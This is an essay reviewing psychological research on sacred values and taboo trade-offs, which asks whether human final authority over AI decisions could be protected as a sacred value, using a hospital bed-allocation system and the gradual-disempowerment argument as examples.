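# Sacred Values, Taboo Trade-offs and the Protection of Human Authority over AI

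## What is a sacred value, and why might human authority need to be one?

A sacred value is one that a community considers so important that it is wrong even to weigh it against money or convenience. Human life is the usual example, and psychologists have also studied body organs, votes and ancient forests. A newer question is whether people could come to regard human control over decisions in the same way, now that artificial intelligence (AI) makes it easier to give up that control.

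Suppose a hospital has too few intensive-care beds for its patients, and a company offers it an AI system that decides who gets one. In trials the system made fewer errors than the senior doctors who now make these decisions, and it costs less. Under the contract, nobody on the staff can overrule the system, because in the trials the doctors' corrections mostly made things worse. One administrator asks how many lives and how much money the hospital would save. Her colleague thinks a human must have the final say on who gets treatment, whatever the figures are. He may even feel that asking for them compromises this principle.

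### Sacred values and three kinds of trade-off

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one to which a moral community gives infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out comparing it or trading it with ordinary values. Sacred values can be religious or secular, and the paper's examples include the fundamentalist's faith in God, the social democrat's belief in racial equality and the radical libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy. Human authority over machines could be another secular example.

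Decision researchers use a similar term, "protected value". Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, use it for a value that a person thinks nobody should sacrifice for any benefit, however small the sacrifice and however large the benefit. The two terms largely overlap, but a sacred value belongs to a community, whereas researchers measure protected values one respondent at a time. The difference matters for the hospital because a single doctor's private refusal will not stop the contract, but a profession or a public that condemns such contracts might.

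*Protected Values* (1997), by Baron and Spranca, adds the theory that these values concern absolute rules about actions rather than their consequences. Baron and Leshner give the example of people with a protected value for forests, who say that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would affect neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour. Such judgments are consequence-insensitive, meaning that the person would keep them whatever the benefits or harms.

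Trade-offs come in three kinds, depending on which of the values involved are sacred. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary value against another, as when someone pays a gardener. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, as when someone offers money for a kidney or a baby. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when a surgeon has one donated liver and two dying patients.

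The hospital's choice could be routine, taboo or tragic, depending on who describes it. It is routine if human authority over treatment is merely a habit with some practical advantages, and taboo if that authority is sacred and the company is selling a cheaper service. But the company also promises fewer errors, and errors in intensive care kill people, so a clever salesman will present the choice as tragic. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who meet taboo trade-offs with outrage often acquiesce when someone reframes them as routine or tragic. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, similarly argues that individuals can stop feeling bound by weapons taboos in war when norms conflict. Anyone who hopes to protect human authority by making it sacred should therefore expect opponents to emphasize lives saved and say little about money.

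### When comparing is already a betrayal

People object to the mere comparison partly because some comparisons are hard, and they have no practice in working out how much of one thing they would give up for another very different thing. But difficulty cannot fully explain the objection, since shoppers compare apples with oranges all the time and feel no shame about it.

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, draw on the philosophical idea of constitutive incommensurability. Two values are constitutively incommensurable when people believe that weighing one against the other undermines it, or in Fiske and Tetlock's phrase, that "to compare is to destroy". They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who says it is impoverishing to compare a marriage with an increase in salary. Similarly, a man might work out what salary would compensate him for losing his oldest friend, then turn down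 a job that would end the friendship because it pays slightly less than that. He would keep the friend, but the friend would be right to feel insulted, because part of being a friend is not having such a figure.

It is less obvious that authority works like friendship. People hand decisions to pilots, lawyers and surgeons every day without feeling that they have betrayed anything. But a citizen who sells his vote or a judge who sells her verdicts does something worse than make a bad deal, and Fiske and Tetlock count the basic rights and responsibilities of democratic citizenship among the things people prefer to think of as priceless. If human authority over AI is constitutively incommensurable with money, the reason is probably also civic, because a people willing to sell its power to decide has stopped governing itself, whatever the price.

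Fiske's theory of social relationships holds that people organise their dealings with each other in four ways: by sharing in common, by rank, by equal turns and shares, and by market price. A trade-off becomes taboo when someone values a thing that belongs to one kind of relationship in the terms of another, and people usually react worst when market pricing enters communal life. Rank, however, has no built-in rule about who should hold it. Fiske and Tetlock note that a person can always defend ranking by performance on cost-benefit grounds, since it puts the most effective people in charge. The AI company makes the same argument for putting its system in charge. Whether this offends people depends on cultural rules about which kind of relationship governs what, and when a case is new, people look for a familiar analogy. People who think of the bed-allocating system as a better thermometer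 will see a routine purchase, but those who think of it as an unelected judge may not.

### An infinite price

Economists describe the same refusal through the marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which one good can replace another while leaving a person equally well off. If someone would accept £50 for losing a small unit of a good, the rate is £50 per unit. For a protected value, as Baron and Leshner explain, the rate is infinite because no sum of money makes up for the loss.

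Treating a sacred value as infinite makes it hard to add up people's preferences. If ninety-nine people would each pay £10 a year to keep doctors in charge of admissions and one other calls the arrangement infinitely valuable, the average is infinite and that one person decides the result for everybody. If another respondent then calls the lives that the machine would save infinitely valuable, the sum is undefined. Even a single infinite value is almost impossible to honour, because a hospital that took it literally would have to spend its last pound on human decision-makers before buying any drugs. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues remark that people who hold such values act as if the values had infinite utility, and that it is not clear the idea is even coherent.

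Tetlock and colleagues note that a community's declared policy towards a sacred value is an expressed preference, which its members' actual choices may contradict. "Infinite" describes what people say and what they refuse to discuss much more reliably than it describes what they do.

Refusing to trade off a value can be defended without claiming that the value is infinite. Baron and Leshner recall an argument that utilitarian philosophers have made since John Stuart Mill. Even if all values are commensurable in principle, people should sometimes follow a rule without exceptions, because real exceptions are rare and people would misidentify them. Their example is terrorism. Most political terrorists believe that they serve the greater good, and in hindsight essentially none have been right, so a person does better never to commit terrorism, even when it seems justified. An official who decides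 case by case whether a machine should have the last word could make a similar mistake, especially if the harm builds up over many cases and is invisible in any one of them.

### What final authority is

Final authority is the power to make, veto or reverse a decision, with no machine able to override it. Delegation here means giving an AI system the power to decide, rather than asking it for advice.

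Humans can keep final authority while doing very little of the work. Software could read every scan, estimate each patient's chances and draft the admissions list, and humans would still have final authority as long as a doctor could replace one name with another. People can also do the work without having authority, as nurses and surgeons would in a hospital where a machine decides whom they treat. Doctors who are only consulted have some influence but no authority, for example if the system gives their opinions a tenth of the weight in its ranking. A general dislike of AI is also weak evidence of whether someone cares about human authority. A patient who cannot stand chatbots may be indifferent to how the hospital allocates beds, while an engineer who uses AI all day may insist that a human be accountable for every admission.

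Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that meaningful human agency requires a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. It does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component. On this view, a hospital board that can cancel an AI system's contract next month has kept important authority, even though no doctor can overrule the system tonight. That may be little consolation to a patient who loses a bed tonight. A taboo on delegation would have to specify whether it protects individual decisions, the power to change the system, or both.

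People can also keep authority on paper but lose it in practice. Suppose the hospital, after some complaints, requires a duty doctor to approve each list. If forty lists arrive every hour, the reasons for the rankings are opaque, and the doctor must justify every change to a manager in writing, the doctor will approve nearly everything. This is nominal oversight, in which a human formally approves the decision but has no real chance to change it. Formal authority is the legal or official right to decide, and effective authority is the ability to change the decision. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how formal authority could persist after effective authority has disappeared, as delegation accumulates and the institutions through which people contest decisions weaken. A taboo that protected only the doctor's signature would not prevent this loss of effective authority.

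### Gradual disempowerment

So far the example involves only one hospital, which could later correct a mistake. The case for something as drastic as a sacred value rests on a claim about what happens when nearly every institution gets the same offer.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make that claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems have needed people to function, which they think is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen these systems run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse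 to cooperate. A government that lives on oil revenue instead of taxes has less need to listen to its citizens.

AI could remove that dependence one role at a time. A firm that keeps strict human oversight will, they expect, be slower and more expensive than a rival that cedes control to machines, and may even fail. States face similar pressure from other states. The dependence could disappear without any AI system seizing power or any manager intending it, because each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it.

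Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread between the three systems through the same connections that might otherwise let governments restrain firms and public opinion restrain governments. Firms that grow rich through automation can spend the money on lobbying and on changing attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A remedy in one system can also create a problem in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it relieves the economic loss, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Elections might continue while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

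The argument is conceptual, and its historical parallels illustrate the mechanism but do not measure its strength. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Showing that the loss would be permanent requires explaining why all of these would fail.

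Still, if the argument is even roughly right, ordinary commitments to human control have a weakness, which is that a large enough gain can outweigh them. Suppose an organisation values human authority at some finite amount V and would gain an amount G by delegating. It keeps humans in charge while G is smaller than V. As AI systems improve and get cheaper, G rises, and unless the gains level off first, it passes V. A good argument or a subsidy can raise V, but this only delays that point. If a commitment is exempt from the calculation, no gain can override it, which is why a sacred value looks like a possible way to limit delegation. Communities would also help enforce it, because they tend to condemn those who trade away what they hold sacred, and that condemnation could affect competitors that one firm's scruples would not.

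Kulveit and colleagues list cultural norms in favour of human agency among the possible remedies, but they expect such limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the greater the incentive to circumvent it, and countries that hold back may lose ground to others. A sacred value would not remove that incentive, but at best would make fewer people willing to act on it. Culture is also one of the three systems they expect AI to transform, so AI could change the very norm meant to limit its influence.

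Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios model only positive feedback, in which each loss of human influence makes the next one easier, and omit the social mechanisms that counteract it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Psychologists also describe reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that people feel they are losing. Jedlička thinks that many people already feel threatened by AI's advance into what they had regarded as sacred human territory. He expects paths to branch and differ between countries, with serious conflict along some of them.

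The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider checks and balances and give reasons why they might backfire. But they say little about how resistance forms or what it could achieve, and Jedlička is right that a forecast of human passivity needs more defence than they give it. If people came to treat human authority as sacred, that would be the kind of negative feedback he finds missing. But his own examples do not show that such feedback succeeds. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest breaks out. Reactance also depends on people noticing the threat. A hospital that announced a machine with unreviewable power over its beds would probably provoke it, but might not if it left the duty doctor's signature on the form.

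## How do people react when a sacred value is given a price?

People who hold something sacred tend to get angry when someone offers to buy it, and they often want to punish whoever made or considered the offer. If human authority were sacred, this anger would be the main obstacle to a contract like the hospital's. Psychologists have looked for this reaction in students, Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees, and people who could sell their professed beliefs for cash.

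### Outrage and moral cleansing

According to Tetlock and colleagues' sacred-value-protection model, people who see a threat to a sacred value behave more like theologians guarding a doctrine than economists looking for a good bargain. If they believe that someone has considered selling something sacred, they respond with moral outrage. They judge the person to be cruel, irrational or even insane, they feel anger and contempt, and they want to punish him. The model also predicts that they will want to punish anyone who lets him off. If the hospital's staff held human authority sacred, a doctor who didn't condemn the administrator for proposing the AI contract would get into trouble too. Most people would rather leave punishment to others, so a norm is easier to enforce if failing to punish is itself an offence.

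The model also predicts that a person who receives the offer will feel tainted merely by contemplating it, even if he refuses. The researchers' explanation is that people apparently go along with a proposition at first, so even someone who refuses has agreed for a moment. The longer he thinks about it, the worse he should feel. To remove the taint he engages in moral cleansing, meaning symbolic acts that reaffirm his loyalty to the community's values. The model predicts that people will repair the specific value under threat and not just do good deeds in general. For example, a doctor who had caught herself putting a price on her profession's authority would campaign for that authority, because giving blood would do less to remove the taint.

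Between 1991 and 1994 the team recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups and classified 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxist socialists. The students judged five routine trades, such as buying a house or paying a cleaner, and nine taboo ones, including selling organs, votes or adoption rights for orphans, and paying someone else to serve one's prison sentence. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones. The more outraged students also tended to think worse of a student politician who declined to oppose funding for a group that had invited a speaker who favoured selling adoption rights. This fits the prediction that people punish those who fail to punish others, although the correlations were modest (0.29 and 0.36).

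Libertarians hardly minded any of the trades, while socialists disliked even the routine ones more than everyone else did. So outrage depends on a person's community, as the definition of a sacred value would suggest. A taboo on delegating decisions to AI could also be missing in some communities, which would be a problem if the people who felt no outrage were the ones building and buying the systems.

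To test for cleansing, the researchers asked every student to volunteer against a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half got this request before they saw the list of trades and half got it afterwards. Liberals' average willingness to volunteer was 4.35 when the request came first and 5.68 when it came after the list, while conservatives averaged 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to libertarians, who stayed near 2, or to Marxists, who were above 5 either way.

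The result fits the model, but Tetlock and colleagues concede another explanation. The list may have convinced students that supporters of such markets were a serious political force, so that volunteering was a sensible response to a threat and had little to do with feeling dirty. The students also only said they intended to volunteer, and nobody checked who would have turned up.

### Why thinking it over makes things worse

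In a second experiment, 228 participants each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital administrator who must decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver. In the taboo versions, the transplant costs $1,000,000, which the hospital could spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic versions, there is only one liver, and a six-year-old boy who is just as ill also needs it. Robert either finds the decision easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very difficult and makes it after much thought. He then either saves Johnny or doesn't. The average outrage at Robert, again from 1 to 7, was as follows.

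| | Saves Johnny | Does not save Johnny | Decides easily and quickly | Decides with difficulty, after long thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taboo (Johnny or the money) | 2.45 | 5.41 | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic (Johnny or the other boy) | 3.72 | 3.81 | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants judged Robert more harshly for deliberating at length when he was choosing between a child and money, but more favourably when he was choosing between two children. Outrage was lowest (1.51) when he immediately chose Johnny over the money, and highest (5.71) when he agonised and then kept the money. Even when he saved Johnny, participants thought less of him if he had agonised first.

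To measure cleansing, the researchers also asked participants how willing they were to help a campaign for organ donation. Readers of the taboo versions were more willing (4.88) than readers of the tragic ones (4.06), and willingness was especially high if Robert had taken a long time over a taboo choice (5.33), even when he ended up saving Johnny. After seeing the data, the researchers guessed that people felt it had been a close call and that the decision might be different next time.

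Speed and difficulty always changed together in this experiment, so we can't tell whether people resent the time Robert takes or the doubt he feels. The taboo versions are also odd, because better equipment and better doctors presumably save patients too. Participants seem to have treated the million dollars as mere money, though Robert could have described it as a way to save other people's children. Outrage and cleansing each appeared in both experiments, but only the second tested the effect of deliberation. Neither experiment appears to have had a direct replication, in which a different team repeats the same procedure on new people, though one may exist.

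If the deliberation effect is real, it would both protect a taboo and make it hard to examine. An administrator who asked how many lives and how much money an AI system would save would lose standing, even if she then rejected the contract. Few people would propose delegating decisions to AI, and nobody would find out what is lost by refusing. Officials who did the calculation anyway would have a reason to hide it, much as a company might if it expected jurors to punish it for doing a cost-benefit analysis. But if the vendor reframed the choice as tragic, the same psychology would favour him, because a committee that spent a year on the question would look conscientious.

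### Bigger offers, angrier refusals

The students had nothing to lose in Johnny's case, which was fictional. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people about a conflict they were living in. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all from the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the Palestinian students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

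All of them opposed compromise on the issues in question. Some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify it. The researchers call these people moral absolutists and count the issue as sacred for them. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees. The others had a strong preference that they did not treat as sacred.

Each participant responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal: the basic deal, the same deal with a material benefit added, or the same deal with a symbolic concession by the other side. There were two sets of deals for each population, and most deals involved a two-state solution.

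| Participants | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
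| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claims to a right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the refugees' right of return as legitimate but absorbs none | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
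| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

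Adding a benefit to the deal, such as a billion dollars a year, made moral absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence in all three populations. People with strong preferences were less angry and less supportive of violent opposition when the offer included a benefit, as one would expect in ordinary bargaining, where a deal plus money is better than the deal alone.

Ginges and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that a sacred value comes with a rule against measuring it on a material scale, and that a large payment makes it more obvious that someone is breaking that rule. Similarly, if someone offended you by trying to buy your friendship, doubling the sum wouldn't help. The effect didn't require money, since in two of the six sets of deals the added benefit was a life free of violence.

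This bears on the worry that the gains from delegation, G, will outgrow V, the value people place on human authority. People with a strong preference for human authority will still delegate if G is large enough. Absolutists may resist more as G rises, which would protect human authority better than a very high V. For example, a hospital whose doctors held their authority sacred might respond worse to an AI system offered at a discount than to the same system at full price.

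This extrapolation calls for caution for several reasons. The survey compared one added benefit with none, so we can't infer from it how people react when an offer keeps rising for years. It recorded feelings and stated support, but no participant had to turn down an actual payment. The offers came from an enemy or from foreign powers during a violent conflict, where money can look like an attempt to humiliate. A software vendor may not provoke the same suspicion. Absolutists might also differ from other participants in ways besides treating the value as sacred, such as how much they trust the other side, although random assignment means that the added benefit caused the change within each group.

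The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters, and among refugees, the odds of responding with joy to news of a suicide attack fell by about half. The researchers designed these concessions to add nothing material to the deals. For example, Israel's renunciation of its sacred right to the West Bank was added to a deal that already gave the Palestinians a state there. Participants also didn't become more confident that the deal would work. The concessions seem to have mattered because the other side was giving up something sacred too.

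That is encouraging for peace negotiators but less so for anyone relying on a taboo. If an apology or a declaration can calm people who would reject a billion dollars, a company that wants decision-making power would do better to offer symbolic gestures than discounts. It could publicly honour the doctors' right to decide, and perhaps give up a claim it values, without changing the contract.

The researchers who discovered the backfire effect have found it fairly consistently. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) reproduces a summary by one of them, Scott Atran, who says that the group also found it among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. He adds that it occurs for values that originally had no religious content, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. The evidence covers many populations but comes from one research programme, and confirmation by unconnected teams would be stronger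 evidence. The nuclear example shows that people can come to treat a claim about modern technology as sacred, though in this case they refuse to give up the technology.

### Do people refuse when the money is real?

Participants in these studies could not receive any money. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) offered cash to 43 adults, 32 of whom spent most of the experiment in a brain scanner. Researchers can't very well pay people to violate their deepest values, so the team used integrity as a substitute and asked whether people would sign a document that contradicted their beliefs.

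Participants first read 124 statements without having to respond. The statements formed 62 pairs of opposites and ranged from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". Participants then chose the statement in each pair that was true of them, and said whether any sum of money would hypothetically persuade them to disavow it. They learned only after the scan that they could sell their answers in an auction.

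For each answer, a participant could name an asking price between $1 and $100 or refuse to sell. A roll of two ten-sided dice then produced an offer. If the offer was higher than the asking price, the participant sold the answer for the amount offered and later signed a printout containing the opposite statement. Because the dice set the payment, participants had no reason to ask for more than the lowest sum they would accept.

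On average, people put 58.6% of their answers up for sale, but individuals ranged from 8.1% to 100%. The answers few people would sell were mostly about the sanctity of human life, especially children's lives. Twenty-eight of the scanned participants answered the questions again 6 to 14 months later and repeated 96.4% of the answers they had refused to sell. They cited right and wrong to explain 73.2% of the answers they had refused to sell and 27.8% of those they had offered for sale.

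People sold more readily in the auction than they had said they would. This may be because people exaggerate when they say they would refuse, but the hypothetical question was about disavowing a belief for life, whereas the auction required only a non-binding signature.

The bigger problem is that little money was at stake. Each participant's earnings from the auction were the average over all the items, sold and unsold, so selling one more answer could add at most about $1.60. Refusing to deny God for $1.60 doesn't show that the belief is beyond price. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that the value per item was low, but they note that asking prices became rarer towards the $100 limit, which suggests to them that a higher limit would have made little difference. I don't think a pattern in bids below $100 can settle what people would do for a life-changing sum, let alone what a hospital would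 do to save millions.

The scans address whether people treat a sacred value as a very large quantity or as a rule. In *The price of your soul*, statements that participants later refused to sell were associated with more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier studies link to judging right and wrong, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which they link to retrieving rules. Statements that participants offered for sale were associated with more activity in parietal areas, which other studies link to weighing costs and benefits. During these scans, participants were only reading the statements and did not yet know that they could sell any. Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve a rule rather than calculate. If they are right, the "infinite price" of economic theory poorly describes how people think when they refuse to sell.

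Inferring a mental process from an active brain region is risky, because most regions have several functions. The temporoparietal junction is also active when people work out what somebody else believes, and the prefrontal area is known to be involved in language. The team found that legality, sentence length, grammar and the richness of a concept mostly could not explain the pattern. But they identified the "right and wrong" area partly from what participants said about their choices months later, so the scan evidence is not independent of self-report. Two other areas the team had expected to respond to utility, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, were no more active for the statements people would sell.

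Such imaging can show that the brain responds differently, on average, to values people will sell and values they won't, and that this difference exists before any bargaining starts. That is some evidence against the cynical view that refusals are all posturing. Imaging can't identify the price at which a particular person would give in.

The closest thing to a replication is *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* by Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019). They scanned the brains of 30 men in Barcelona who supported the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba as the men rated their willingness to fight and die for various causes. Areas that earlier work links to calculating costs were less active for sacred causes than for others. This agrees with the general idea, but the task was different, and two of the researchers had also worked on the auction study. The review *Prestige, Pride, and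 Belief* also points out that participants chosen for their extremism are a weak basis for predictions about anyone else.

### Easy refusals and hard ones

Looking up a rule should be quicker than doing a calculation, and taboo choices do seem to feel easy. In two experiments, students at the University of Zurich took the role of decision-maker. In one taboo choice, they were president of a village that had suffered a flood and could fund either flood protection or a facelift of the village square. In the tragic version, the alternative to flood protection was a training project for unemployed teenagers. The routine choice was between a job with more pay and one with more holiday.

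In the first experiment, which had 84 participants, average difficulty on a scale from 1 to 7 was 2.34 for taboo choices, 2.89 for routine ones and 5.25 for tragic ones. Taboo choices were easier than routine ones even though they felt slightly more unpleasant. The second experiment, with 130 students and a better measure of difficulty, found the same order (3.11, 3.77 and 4.64), but the difference in unpleasantness between taboo and routine choices was no longer statistically significant. *What's bad is easy* (Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, 2007) used 22 potentially taboo scenarios and also found that people can be upset by a choice and still find it easy. *Taboo or tragic* (2008) adds that tragic choices leave people less confident in their decisions.

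So the contrast between easy taboo choices and hard tragic ones has been replicated more than the effect of Robert's hesitation. I'm less sure that sacredness explains all of the contrast. In a village that has just flooded, flood protection is a much better use of money than new paving, and that alone would make the taboo choice easy. The two jobs in the tragic choice were closer in value. A fairer test would set a sacred value against a tempting ordinary benefit.

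Ease matters because many decisions about authority will be made by people who are busy, tired or under pressure from a salesman. A duty doctor with forty lists an hour cannot estimate the long-run effect of letting a machine overrule her, but she can apply a rule that a human decides. She also doesn't have to recalculate anything when the vendor brings new figures. But the rule is easy to apply only when it means giving up nothing more than money or convenience. If she believes that patients will die because of her refusal, the choice becomes tragic, and she is likely to find it hard and to doubt herself afterwards.

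Research on moral dilemmas, in which people decide whether to harm one person to save several, is mixed on whether people fall back on rules when they have no time to think. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* reports that people with little time gave fewer utilitarian answers (those that save more people) in dilemmas that caused a lot of inner conflict, and that some switched to utilitarian answers when they had longer. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* found the opposite. Utilitarian answers fell from 52.9% to 43.7% when people deliberated, and to 37.0% after group discussion.

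According to *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, the evidence converges on intuition favouring strict rules when harm is direct, but not when it is a side effect. This works against a taboo on delegation, because nobody is directly harmed when a doctor lets the machine's list stand, and any loss of human control would be a side effect of many such decisions.

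Rules that are easy to follow can also be expensive. *The price of not putting a price on love* (2016) found that people avoid weighing money against their loved ones, and that they spend more because they don't look for cheaper options or ask for a lower price. A hospital that refused to compare human authority with money could overpay in the same way, for instance by keeping three doctors on an admissions panel when one would have just as much power to say no.

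## How firm are sacred values when stakes, odds or wording change?

People who say they would never trade something away have often not tried hard to think of a case in which they would. Someone who agrees that no benefit could justify clearing an ancient rainforest may not have considered whether a cure for malaria would. Baron and Leshner suspected that many protected values are careless generalisations of this kind, and ran seven small experiments to see whether people would back down. If "a human must always have the final say" is another such generalisation, the company selling the bed-allocating system may only need a good counterexample to change people's minds.

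### Asking for exceptions

In the first experiment, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals or eating tuna from boats that kill dolphins. In 57% of cases the students said the action was never acceptable, however great the benefits. The figure ranged from 28% for eating the tuna to 90% for a company dumping its rubbish in a river. Leshner then asked them to think of benefits that would make each action acceptable, and invited them to change their answers. The students found such benefits for about half of their "never acceptable" answers but changed only about 10% of them.

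Many students, then, could describe an exception to a rule and still call the rule absolute. They may have meant something more qualified than the two available answers allowed, so a second experiment gave 50 people online a longer list of reasons. In 38% of cases, they still said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. In 28%, they preferred a general rule with exceptions "if we are sure enough". They chose the utilitarian reason for keeping a strict rule, that people can't reliably recognise the real exceptions, in only 9% of cases.

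The third experiment combined the longer list with a request for counterexamples. People gave up an absolute answer 40% of the time when they found a counterexample and 5% of the time when they didn't. But the overall share of absolute answers fell only from 57% to 54%, partly because some answers that nobody had challenged became stricter.

The fourth experiment, with 63 people, is the most informative because some participants had to find counterexamples for only half of the items. Among these participants, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the challenged items and barely changed on the others (46% and 47%). Finding an exception to one absolute answer evidently didn't make people doubt their other absolute answers. Most of the exceptions involved trading like for like, such as lives for lives or species for species, although earlier questions about such trades may have suggested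 them.

These experiments probably underestimate how firmly a community would defend something it held sacred. The participants were mostly students answering alone, so nobody would condemn them for relenting, and the instructions implied that relenting was reasonable. On the other hand, the experimenters asked only once for a counterexample, while a salesman can supply a vivid one and come back next month with another.

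### When two absolutes conflict

Baron and Leshner also asked 52 people to imagine being President of the United States and choosing between cuts to programmes such as famine relief, civil-rights enforcement and cancer surgery for the poor. Participants resolved conflicts between two protected programmes much as they did conflicts between two ordinary ones. They gave one programme priority in 53% of the protected pairs and 57% of the ordinary pairs, and otherwise often took something from both. In about two thirds of the protected pairs, they didn't think it morally wrong to cut one programme to spare the other. But they were more likely to say that the choice could always be avoided when the programmes were protected (23% against 12%).

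People can apparently hold several absolute values comfortably as long as they believe these won't conflict. Someone who wants them to compromise can therefore create a conflict between them, which helps explain why redescribing a taboo trade-off as tragic so often works. Tetlock points out that finite resources put at least an implicit price on medical care, legal representation and endangered species, yet people insist that these things have no price. A tragic description relieves the resulting discomfort by putting something sacred on both sides. The hospital's savings are described in terms of the patients they could treat, so an administrator who accepts the contract can see herself as choosing between lives.

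By contrast, a routine description hides the sacred value. The company might call its product an upgrade to the bed-management software and never mention authority, although neither description changes who can overrule the machine.

Redescribing a trade-off doesn't persuade everyone, and some people still object even when the consequences improve. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*, an economist's blog post about Tetlock's surveys, reports that about 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoption, and that 60% still did under more favourable conditions. That would mean about a third of the opponents changed their minds. Information can also shift opinion without any change in the conditions. In *Sacred Values?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015) raised Americans' support for organ payments from 52% to 72% by explaining how payments could ease the shortage.

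People in power face such conflicts too. As an example of a weapons taboo that stopped restraining someone, Dolan cites General George Marshall, the head of the United States Army, who proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese in 1945. Dolan argues that whether a state uses such weapons may depend on how widely other decision-makers and the public perceive the same clash of norms. By analogy, persuading one hospital administrator that her choice is tragic may achieve little if her board and her patients still think it's about money.

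Even an economic argument can work better if it concerns a loss. Baron and Leshner note that some people who wouldn't destroy a forest for economic gain would do so to prevent an economic loss, though the same outcome can often be described either way. A company that says it wants to delegate decisions to AI to increase its profits may therefore meet more resistance than one that says it will otherwise go bankrupt. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, more and more companies will be able to say truthfully that they would go bankrupt without delegating.

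### Small harms and long odds

If a value is infinite, neither the size of a violation nor its probability should matter. According to *Protected Values*, people with protected values claim that the amount of harm makes no difference, and those who hold such a value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. But people with protected values are less consistent in their choices than in what they say.

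Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one eater in a million to the extinction of several species, and the benefits ranged from cheaper American wheat to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. The researchers counted a value as protected if a participant said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even then. When the benefit was certain, participants approved the wheat in the following shares of cases.

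| Chance of harm | Value not protected | Value protected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Protected values made a large difference at every level of risk, so the people who professed them weren't just posturing. But those who had demanded no harm at all still accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of harm 43% of the time.

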